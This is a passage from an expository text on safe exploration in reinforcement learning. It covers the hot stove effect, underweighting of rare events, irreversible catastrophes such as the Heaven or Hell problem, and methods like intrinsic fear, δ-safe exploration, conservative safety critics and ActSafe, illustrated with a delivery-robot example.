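Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the possible outcomes and their probabilities with people who learned them by sampling. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, and Hertwig and colleagues argued that people who sample give them too little. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) later described the differences between the two kinds of choice as systematic. Its data, from 28 publications, are available as *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018).

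In 2003, Barron and Erev had participants choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is worse on average, with a mean of −3.2, but it loses nothing nine times in ten, and participants chose it 60% of the time.

How far such results apply to algorithms depends on their cause. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a proposal by Fox and Hadar that the cause is sampling error: people take few samples, and most small samples contain fewer rare events than the true probability implies. Any person or program with little data has this problem. If people also discount rare events that they have seen, the results apply less to algorithms, because a program that averages all its data equally does not discount those events.

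The tendency to rely on small samples and the hot stove effect can push people in opposite directions. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated three of Barron and Erev's problems to weigh one against the other. In each problem, 42 students in Kyoto chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. They knew nothing about the payoffs in advance and saw only the result of the button they pressed. The table shows how often participants in each study chose the option with the higher mean.

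| Better option | Worse option | Students in Kyoto, 2009 | Barron and Erev's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points with probability 0.8 | 3 points for certain | 48% | 63% |
| 4 points with probability 0.2 | 3 points with probability 0.25 | 55% | 51% |
| 32 points with probability 0.1 | 3 points for certain | 22% | 28% |

The problem in the top row separates the two tendencies. The risky button usually pays more than the safe one, so people who rely on small samples should prefer it. People who stop pressing it after a zero or two should come to prefer the safe button. Barron and Erev's 63% rate of risky choices suggested that small samples matter more, but Fujikawa read his 48% as a sign that the two tendencies are about equally strong. In the bottom row, both tendencies favour the safe button, and few people in either study chose the risky one, although it was the better option.

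The comparison is weak evidence because it is between two separate groups of people, and Fujikawa reports no test of the difference between them. Individual students differed widely in the first problem. Two never pressed the better button and three pressed it once in 400 choices, while five pressed it more than 90% of the time. The students who pressed it once may have seen a zero and avoided it afterward, as the hot stove effect predicts, but the published totals do not show what they saw.

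Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the hot stove effect for a single uncertain option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They looked for it in a task with many related options. Their 101 online participants played a beekeeper who met 16 varieties of bee, four times each, and decided every time whether to harvest or avoid the hive. A harvest from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10. The bees differed in four features, such as wings and antennae, and the four dangerous varieties were those with a particular combination of two of these features.

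One group learned what a hive contained only if they tried to harvest it. The other group also learned what was in the hives they avoided. In a final test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 71.5% of the time and the fully informed group 81.5%. By the end of training, both groups rarely approached dangerous bees, but the group with less feedback also avoided more of the friendly ones. Many of its members seemed to follow a rule based on one feature, such as "avoid striped bees", and never approached the harmless striped varieties that would have disproved it. On average, the group with less feedback estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, and the fully informed group estimated 28.2%. The true share was 25%, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

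Rich and Gureckis also ran the task on a computer model of category learning, which is more direct evidence about algorithms. The model fell into the same trap when it saw only the results of its own choices and could learn which features to attend to. It avoided the trap when they switched off attention learning, and also when they gave it the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives. The trap therefore came from which hives the model had data on, not how much data it had. A neural network that generalises across states could plausibly spread a false alarm in the same way.

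None of these experiments can show how often an algorithm will misjudge a rare hazard. The bad outcomes occurred in 10% or more of the relevant choices, far more often than accidents on the shortcut, and no outcome stopped a participant from continuing. People also get bored, guess at patterns and forget. A researcher with a question about a particular algorithm can run that algorithm.

### When the correction fades

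With a step size of 0.1, 29 trips without another accident are enough for the robot to rate the shortcut above the safe route again. The chance of such a run is $0.99^{29}$, or about 75%.

A greedy robot would never make those trips, because it would stop taking the shortcut after the accident. An $\epsilon$-greedy robot with $\epsilon = 0.1$ still takes the shortcut on one morning in 20, so it needs about 580 mornings to make 29 trips. After that, it takes the shortcut on 19 mornings in 20 until its next accident, which comes about 105 mornings later on average. Over the whole cycle, it averages about 1.7 accidents per 1,000 mornings, compared with 0.5 for an $\epsilon$-greedy robot that keeps the right values. The hot stove effect slows the cycle but doesn't stop it. A step size that shrinks over time would stop it, but engineers often keep the step size fixed so that the robot can adapt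 when roads change.

A neural network that has learned to avoid a danger can forget it because it no longer encounters it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks, which train on a store of past experience called a replay buffer. Once the policy avoids a catastrophe, new experience no longer includes it, and the old examples eventually drop out of the buffer. Training on other states still changes the network's weights, and so its estimates for the dangerous states, which can then rise with no data to correct them. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because the catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the training data.

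In the game Adventure Seeker, the player stands on a slope and moves left or right by a small, slightly random step. The reward at each turn is the player's height, but going too far in either direction means falling off, which ends the episode. Going right below a certain height and left above it is enough to solve the game. A network trained on this game learned a good policy early on, then drifted to one that always went right, and it kept falling off periodically for the rest of training. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network settled into failing at a constant rate.

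The proposed remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, $F$, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the method saves the states that came just before it in a danger buffer, which it never empties, and it puts other states in a safe buffer. It trains $F$ on equal numbers from each. The Q-network's target then includes a penalty:

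$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. The designer has to supply only the ability to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. The method also earned higher rewards than the ordinary network on three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. It lost fewer lives on *Asteroids*, but about as many on *Seaquest*. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the *Seaquest* agent may have found a way to trade lives for points, in which case a better memory of the danger would not have made it safer.

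They also tried replaying the catastrophic states more often, much as Li and colleagues later suggested for sparse costs, but found no improvement over the ordinary network. How early the warning came mattered more. On Cart-Pole, a warning five steps before the pole fell was too late to save it, so they extended the warning range to 20 steps.

Intrinsic fear keeps examples of a harm but doesn't record how rare it was. If the learner takes each of the two roads 100 times and has one accident, on the shortcut, the danger buffer contains only the shortcut, and about half of the safe buffer is the shortcut too. Trained on equal numbers from each buffer, $F$ would rate the shortcut at about 0.67. With 1,000 trips on each road and still only one accident, the rating would be about the same, although a road with that accident rate is worth taking. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy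 enters the danger zone with probability at most $p$, the method guarantees that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda p$. This bound is useful when the best policy stays away from danger, but it allows a large loss when the best road has an occasional accident.

### Robots that do not come back

Both Denrell's model and intrinsic fear assume that the learner is still there after the bad result. Suppose instead that an accident on the shortcut destroys the robot. A company sends out 1,000 identical robots, and each takes the shortcut every morning for 50 mornings or until it is lost. About

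$$1{,}000 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 605$$

of them remain at the end, and every one has a perfect record. Each survivor's average reward is exactly +1. The hot stove effect has turned around. In Denrell's model, unlucky learners keep estimates that are too low, and these pull the average down. Here the unlucky learners are gone, and all the remaining estimates are too high by the same amount.

Pooling the survivors' records makes the estimate worse. The pooled records contain 30,250 trips without an accident, so the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about one in 10,000. The true rate is 100 times higher. The rule is valid for a complete set of trips, but these records exclude every trip that ended in an accident.

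The same gap can appear even if every robot survives. If the software saves a trip's data only when the robot reaches its destination, accidents never enter the training set. An engineer can close the gap by logging the start of each trip and treating any trip without a recorded end as a possible accident.

The company can also find the true rate by counting the robots that failed to return. It lost about 395 in some 39,500 trips, or one in 100. A single robot cannot make that count because its first accident ends its learning, so it needs another source of information about irreversible harm.

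## Irreversible harm: what cannot be learned by trying

If an accident destroys the robot, its safety depends on what it knows before its first trip. A robot that knows nothing has no safe way to find out which roads are dangerous, whatever learning method it uses. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Some untried actions are catastrophic.
2. Other untried actions are much better than anything the learner already does.
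3. Nothing the learner knows beforehand tells the good actions from the catastrophic ones.
4. The learner gets evidence about an action only by trying it.
5. The learner cannot make good a catastrophe afterwards.

Trying unknown actions may cause a catastrophe, but avoiding them may mean missing most of the available reward, so no learner can guarantee both safety and near-best reward. This argument depends on the premise that some unknown actions may be much better than the known ones. If a robot knew that its safe route was nearly the best one, it could keep to that route and lose very little.

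### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the argument to a choice between two actions, which it calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

Suppose the robot is at a fork. One road leads to a town where it earns 1 a day, the other leads into a pit where it earns 0, and it can never leave either place. It has no data when it chooses, so it takes the left road with the same probability $p$ wherever the town is. Its expected reward over $T$ days is

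$$pT \ \text{ if the town is on the left}, \qquad (1-p)T \ \text{ if the town is on the right}$$

The best possible reward is $T$ in both cases. The two shortfalls, $(1-p)T$ and $pT$, add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. No algorithm can do better, because it can choose only $p$.

Now suppose the robot can also stay at the fork for a reward of 0.4 a day. If it stays, it avoids the pit but gets $0.6T$ less than it would in the town. If it tosses a coin to choose a road, it loses only $0.5T$ on average but has a 50% chance of ending up in the pit. A robot that starts out rating both roads highly makes a false-safe error about the pit, which experience corrects only once it is in the pit. One that rates both poorly makes a false alarm about the town, which experience never corrects.

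A single trip at least settles the question at the fork, but if a shortcut destroys the robot once in 100 trips, the robot must risk itself many times to learn anything useful.

### How standard theory avoids the problem

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Bounding the rewards is one way to make this assumption. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, a bad trip loses at most 1 unit of reward. The robot can then test each of ten roads 100 times for a total loss of at most 1,000, which is negligible over a million trips.

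When actions do affect what happens next, theorists often assume resets. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) includes an example in which each episode lasts $H$ steps and can earn 1 per step. The learner begins by choosing among $N$ actions, and all but one lead to a "cemetery" state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. For any algorithm, the worst-case expected regret over $T$ episodes is at least

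$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T, N\}$$

This loss is real, but it stops growing once $T$ exceeds $N$. With ten actions, a learner that tries them one after another fails 4.5 times on average and then never again. Without resets, it would have a 90% chance of ending in the cemetery state on its first choice.

Another common assumption is that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can always return from a bad one. The regret bound for UCRL2 depends on this assumption.

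Another approach is to redefine success. Some guarantees compare the learner only with the best policy from its current situation. A robot in the pit is optimal by this standard whatever it does, because every action there earns the same reward. Plaut and colleagues object that such a guarantee permits the catastrophe.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives the minimum condition for learning to succeed in the long run, which is that a single policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment the learner might face. No policy does this for both versions of the fork. By contrast, *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proves that, for any countable class of environments where mistakes are recoverable, one policy attains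 the best possible upper limit of average reward in all of them.

### Exploring only where return remains possible

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argued that it is unrealistic to assume a learner can always get from any state to any other, because most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They proposed making reachability a constraint instead, so that the learner explores only in ways that leave it able to return to its starting state.

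The learner has a belief $\beta$ about how the world works, in the form of a probability for each possibility. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ from its home state $s_0$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\beta}\big(\pi_r \text{ reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T\big) \ge \delta$$

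The probability covers both the randomness of the world and the learner's uncertainty about it. A single return policy has to work well enough across the possible worlds. Knowing that one of two paths leads home does not make a robot safe if it doesn't know which one and cannot undo a wrong choice.

The learner also can't plan using only its average prediction. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. On average the gate opens half the time, so a planner that used this average would calculate a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The true probability is 50%, however often the learner tries. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar counterexample.

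They proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Their practical method plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the learner is uncertain about an action's effect, which gives a lower bound on the probability of return. Any policy whose lower bound is high enough is safe under the learner's belief, but the method also rejects some safe policies.

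They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, which explored an area of 2 km by 1 km for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and get stuck. They measured exploration by how much it reduced the rover's uncertainty (entropy) about the terrain.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
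| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint that used only the average prediction did equally badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. A safety constraint could therefore help exploration, although lowering the required probability from 0.98 to 0.70 increased exploration nearly fivefold. A required probability of 1 was impossible to meet.

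The rover could avoid craters it had never entered because it started with satellite measurements and could measure heights from a distance. A delivery robot cannot measure the shortcut's accident rate from a distance, so the test is only as reliable as the robot's belief about that rate.

The ability to return is only one kind of safety, since a robot that injures a pedestrian may still be able to return to where it started. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel offered two alternatives. One keeps expected reward above a minimum, as a chemical plant might do to cover its costs while it experiments. The other keeps the system within states that an expert has specified as safe, such as a helicopter's permitted speeds and angles.

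### Agents that have to try everything

A learner could have a weaker goal than low regret, which is to eventually behave well from whatever situation it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this goal is dangerous if the learner has to achieve it in every possible environment.

They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best achievable value. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

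$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Both versions compare the learner with the best value achievable from its current situation, so a learner in a trap can satisfy them.

An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and a fixed plan, carried out from there, would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1. The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call "incapacitated". They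 prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has driven over a shaky bridge five times and then stops doing so forever, although it keeps passing the bridge. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that a sixth crossing brings maximum reward forever. The agent has seen the same data in both worlds, so it also stops after five crossings in the second, where it passes up a perfect future again and again. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal. An agent that is optimal in every computable world can't stop after any finite number of crossings, and the same reasoning applies to every other computable plan. If each crossing destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $m$ crossings is at most

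$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

which goes to zero as $m$ grows. The No Heaven assumption rules out the case in which the agent has already found near-perfect reward and has no reason to look further.

The convergence proof for Q-learning similarly requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. If a shortcut can destroy a robot each time it is taken, the robot will almost surely not survive enough trips to meet this condition.

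The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, and it might be long after the agent's useful life. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The theorem also does not apply to every agent that learns. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring, as Cohen and colleagues show with a choice between two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that the change will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action on the first step is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After the action has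 given 0 at step 100, a later attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent has no reason to try again. If the change comes at step 1,000, the agent will miss the higher reward. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in every world, which is why the theorem's conclusion does not apply to it. Its safety then depends on its initial beliefs, and a Bayesian agent that rates the bridge too highly would still cross it.

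Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Committing or abstaining

Sometimes no mentor is available, but the learner can always decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied what a learner can achieve in this setting in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes its situation. It then either abstains, which earns a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. For the robot, the input might describe the weather, committing would mean driving as usual, and abstaining would mean staying parked.

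The average reward for committing, $r(x,1)$, is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The learner observes

$$r_t = r(x_t, y_t) + \eta_t$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if it commits and 0 if it abstains, and $\eta_t$ is noise that averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have brought. The inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

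Without further assumptions this would be the Heaven or Hell problem again. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy works in the most familiar situation, which they place at the origin, so that $r(0,1) > 0$. They also assume that similar inputs have similar rewards:

$$|r(x,1) - r(x',1)| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

This is called a *Lipschitz condition*, and $L$ limits how fast the reward can change. Suppose $x$ is the depth of snow in centimetres, the robot earns 1 on a clear road, and $L = 0.1$. Driving in 5 cm of snow must then earn at least 0.5 on average, which the robot can calculate without trying it. At 50 cm, the average reward is only guaranteed to be at least −4.

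### Two limits on what caution can do

Regret in this model is the total reward lost by comparison with making the better choice in every round. Liaw and Plaut first show that a learner can't afford to ignore how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose that very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the average distance $\mathbb{E}\|x\|$ to be infinite, and let $r(x,1) = 1 - L\|x\|$. A learner that always commits in the first round then has an expected regret in that round of at least

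$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\|x_1\| - 1\big] = L\,\mathbb{E}\|x_1\| - 1 = \infty$$

Any actual loss is finite, but the possible losses are so large that the expected loss is infinite. It is also infinite if the learner commits with a fixed probability, or first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. The result applies to standard bandit algorithms because they begin by trying every action at least once. It requires inputs from a distribution with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution. With normally distributed inputs, the average distance is finite and so is the expected loss.

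The other theorem shows that caution fails when nothing familiar ever turns up. Suppose that all inputs over $T$ rounds lie at distance $T$ from the origin. Two reward functions fit everything the learner knows:

$$r^+(x,1) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r^-(x,1) = 1 - L\|x\|$$

If $r^+$ is true, a learner that never commits loses $T$. If $r^-$ is true, a single commitment costs $LT - 1$. Abstaining gives no information about which is true, so the chance $q$ that the learner ever commits without having seen a committed reward is the same in both cases. Its regret, averaged over the two cases, is at least

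$$q\,\frac{LT-1}{2} + (1-q)\,\frac{T}{2}$$

This grows in proportion to $T$ for every $q$. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at least 499.5. Smoothness doesn't help here because the only point the learner knows about is too far away. The construction moves the inputs further out as $T$ increases, so it does not rule out learning when the distribution of inputs stays fixed.

### The trusted region

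For a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that limits how far from the familiar the learner may experiment. It draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divides it into cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$. Outside these cubes, the learner always abstains. Inside a cube, it commits unless its data already show that committing is harmful. After $k$ commitments with an average reward of $\hat\mu$, it abandons the cube for good if

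$$\hat\mu + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

Here $\gamma(k)$ is a margin for noise that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the last term allows for differences within the cube. The radius grows slowly, from 6.9 for a thousand rounds to 13.8 for a million. The average reward inside the region therefore can't fall much below $-L\ln T$, a small loss compared with what the learner can earn over $T$ rounds.

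The expected regret is at most of the order of

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr(\|x\| \ge \ln T)$$

where $\sigma$ measures the size of the noise. The first term is the price of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward missed by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution, both grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round goes to zero. If unfamiliar inputs are common, however, the second term shrinks very slowly in relation to $T$.

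The number of dimensions matters even more. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the first term is $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ per round. Reducing this to 0.1 takes $10^{n+2}$ rounds, which is 1,000 for one dimension, 10,000 for two and a trillion for ten. The requirement grows this quickly because the number of cubes grows exponentially with $n$, and the learner has to collect data separately in each. The guarantee may be useful for a robot that judges its situation by snow depth and temperature, but not for one that works from raw camera images.

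Liaw and Plaut also compared their cautious algorithm with a standard optimistic one in simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds. When committing was harmful away from the origin, both algorithms did well with normally distributed inputs. With Cauchy inputs, the optimistic algorithm suffered enormous losses, while the cautious one learned where to commit. The simulations matched the theory's assumptions, and Liaw and Plaut present them only as illustrations.

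The algorithm limits exploration by distance but does not guard against rare accidents. Inside the trusted region, it estimates each cube's reward optimistically and treats an occasional accident as noise. Suppose the shortcut, with one loss of 200 in 100 trips, lies in a single cube, and the robot plans for 100,000 mornings. The smallest value of $\sigma$ that fits this noise is about 66. With the usual constants, the noise margin is still about 2.0 after 100,000 trips, enough to make the average of −1.01 positive when added to it. The robot would almost certainly use the shortcut every morning and have about 1,000 accidents. If it planned for a million mornings, it would stop after roughly 470,000 trips and 4,700 accidents. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the growth of regret in the long run and assumes that the robot can recover from each accident.

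Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a related limit. In their model, a large enough $T$ makes any single loss insignificant, so no error is unconditionally irreparable, whereas falling into a pit that the robot can never leave would be. The algorithm also needs $L$ and $\sigma$ as inputs in advance.

### Which premise to give up

Every positive result about irreversible harm requires dropping at least one of the five premises or adopting a weaker aim. The choice depends on the setting.

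| Premise | Assumption that removes it | Where it is plausible | Where it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some untried actions are catastrophic | Bounded losses | Small, slow robots in an empty room | Road traffic, surgery |
| Others are much better than what the learner does now | A safe fallback that already performs well | A mature process with little left to gain | A new task |
| Nothing known beforehand tells them apart | Prior knowledge of the safety constraint | A few hazards that engineers can list, such as voltage limits | Open-ended work among people |
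| Only trying gives evidence | Smoothness | Harm that grows gradually with speed, slope or temperature | Sudden thresholds |
| Only trying gives evidence | A mentor | A trained person already supervises the system | Many systems per supervisor, or very fast decisions |
| The learner cannot make good a catastrophe | Resets, or a way back from every state | Simulators and laboratories with spare parts | Deployment in the world |

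A safe fallback can be useful even if it performs poorly. In constrained problems, theorists often assume that the learner knows a policy whose cost is below the limit by some margin, and that a mistake can add only so much cost. The learner can then use that margin to explore. If the limit is an expected cost of 0.005 a day, staying parked costs 0 and no road can cost more than 1 a day, the robot may try an unknown road with probability 0.005 each morning. This keeps the expected cost within the limit whatever the road is like. But the robot explores only one morning in 200 on average, and the road may still destroy it even though the expected cost was within the limit. A fallback also has to be safe when the learner needs it. Stopping, for example, is not a safe fallback for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

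How much a robot can infer from a smoothness assumption depends on the value of $L$. Suppose crossing a frozen lake gives an average reward of +1 when the ice is 10 cm thick, but the average can fall to −200 if the ice is 1 cm thinner. Allowing for that drop requires $L = 201$ per centimetre. The reward at 10 cm then guarantees a positive average reward only for ice within about 0.05 mm of that thickness, so the robot learns almost nothing about ice it has not yet crossed. If it assumes a much smaller $L$, it will treat the thinner ice as safe, and its trips across thicker ice may never reveal the mistake.

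## Cautious estimates and safe sets

A robot that cannot safely test thin ice can still act on a cautious estimate of the risk. The caution may reflect uncertainty about the odds that the ice will break, or an aversion to that outcome even when the odds are known.

*Pessimism* deals with ignorance by having the learner act on a bound at the worse end of what the data allow. After 100 accident-free trips on the shortcut, the robot can rule out accident rates above about 3%. At 3%, the shortcut would be worth $1 - 201 \times 0.03 = -5.03$, so a pessimistic robot takes the safe route.

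*Risk aversion* applies even when the learner knows the odds exactly. A designer might use it to keep a robot off a road that is worth taking on average but where the robot loses 200 on one trip in 100. More data can narrow a pessimistic robot's bound, but it would not change the choice of a risk-averse robot that already knows the odds.

Pessimism can also prevent learning, because a robot that avoids a road collects no data on it, and the bound for that road never narrows, much as in the hot stove effect. A useful method has to combine the cautious bound with some way of exploring.

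### A critic trained to expect failure

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assumed very little prior knowledge. Their learner receives only a signal of 1 when a catastrophic failure ends the episode and 0 otherwise. Its critic, $Q_C(s,a)$, estimates the probability of failure after an action, and training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_C(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

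Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored experience and $y$ is the temporal-difference target. The last term fits the data. The first term, with weight $\alpha$, lowers the prediction for actions in $\mathcal{D}$ and raises it for actions the current policy would choose.

For a table of predictions and a fixed target, one can solve for the minimum:

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mathcal{D}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

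where $\mathcal{D}(a \mid s)$ is the action's share of the stored choices in that state. Suppose the robot took the shortcut on 10% of recorded mornings without an accident, and its new policy would take it on 50%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the critic puts the shortcut's failure probability at 0.4, not 0. The method can therefore distrust a road on which it has never seen harm. But once the shortcut makes up half of the record too, the correction is zero.

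Before each step, the learner draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted failure probability among those below a threshold. If none is below it, the learner takes the lowest one anyway, so it has no safe fallback. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V}_C)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability per episode and $\hat{V}_C$ is the recent failure rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds 3%, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass.

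The critic also guides the policy updates, which may change the policy only slightly each time. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the updated policy's failure probability is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, $\delta$ limits the size of the update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in failure probability that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = \epsilon_C = 0.01$ and no overestimate, the bound is above 14, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An overestimate of about 0.14 would reduce the bracketed part to zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the critic overestimating by enough.

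Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Two of the other methods also came close to zero failures eventually, but this one got there much earlier. With $\chi = 0$, the learner still failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The researchers accept that a learner has to fail a few times if it finds out about failure only from the failure signal.

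### How a safe set grows

A learner that starts with some behaviour known to be safe can do better. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts from a *safe set* of policies and enlarges it as the learner finds out how the system responds.

A statistical model gives a predicted next state $\mu_n$ for each state and action, and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ about that prediction. Any dynamics within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction count as plausible. The pessimistic cost of a policy, $P_n(\pi)$, is its highest expected cost under any plausible dynamics. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

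$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $D$ bounds the extra cost of acting like $\pi$ instead of $\pi'$.

Suppose the robot's policies differ only in speed, the cost limit is 5, and each extra km/h can add at most 0.5 to the cost. If 10 km/h has a pessimistic cost of 3, the robot may try speeds up to 14 km/h. Trips at 14 km/h reduce its uncertainty about the cost at that speed. If the pessimistic cost there falls to 4, the robot may try 16 km/h. The safe set stops growing when the remaining margin is too small for another step. A speed of 40 km/h might also be safe, but if the speeds in between are unsafe, the robot will never find out.

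A learner that only pursues reward may have no reason to visit the edge of its safe set. ActSafe therefore begins with an expansion phase, in which it ignores reward and chooses the policy in the set whose trajectories are most uncertain. Later it looks for the most rewarding policy in the enlarged set.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. After enough episodes, the learner also comes close to the best policy that such steps can reach from the starting set. The proof assumes a nonempty starting set, smooth costs, normally distributed noise, and smooth dynamics from a known class of functions with bounded complexity. The required number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

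The formula for $D$ is also very strict. For two policies whose actions always differ by $x$, its main term is $T^2 C_{\max} L_f x/\sigma$ when $x$ is small, where $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step, $L_f$ the smoothness constant and $\sigma$ the noise. With $T = 100$, $C_{\max} = L_f = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a margin of 5 allows actions to differ by only 0.00005. This version is difficult to implement, according to As and colleagues, and their practical version only requires a policy's own pessimistic cost to be within the limit.

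In tests on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the learner used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. It incurred no safety penalties in ten episodes of exploration, while a version without pessimism did.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed. Networks with random starting weights cannot predict danger, so training began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety did not count. After that, ActSafe violated its constraints much less than the other methods. The result applies to a learner that could first encounter the hazards under supervision, which is realistic for some robots, but the learner may still cause harm during that initial period.

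### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that avoids computing a safe set directly. SOOPER starts with one conservative policy $\hat{\pi}$, trained in a simulator or on existing data. A second policy explores, and the learner checks each action it proposes before carrying it out.

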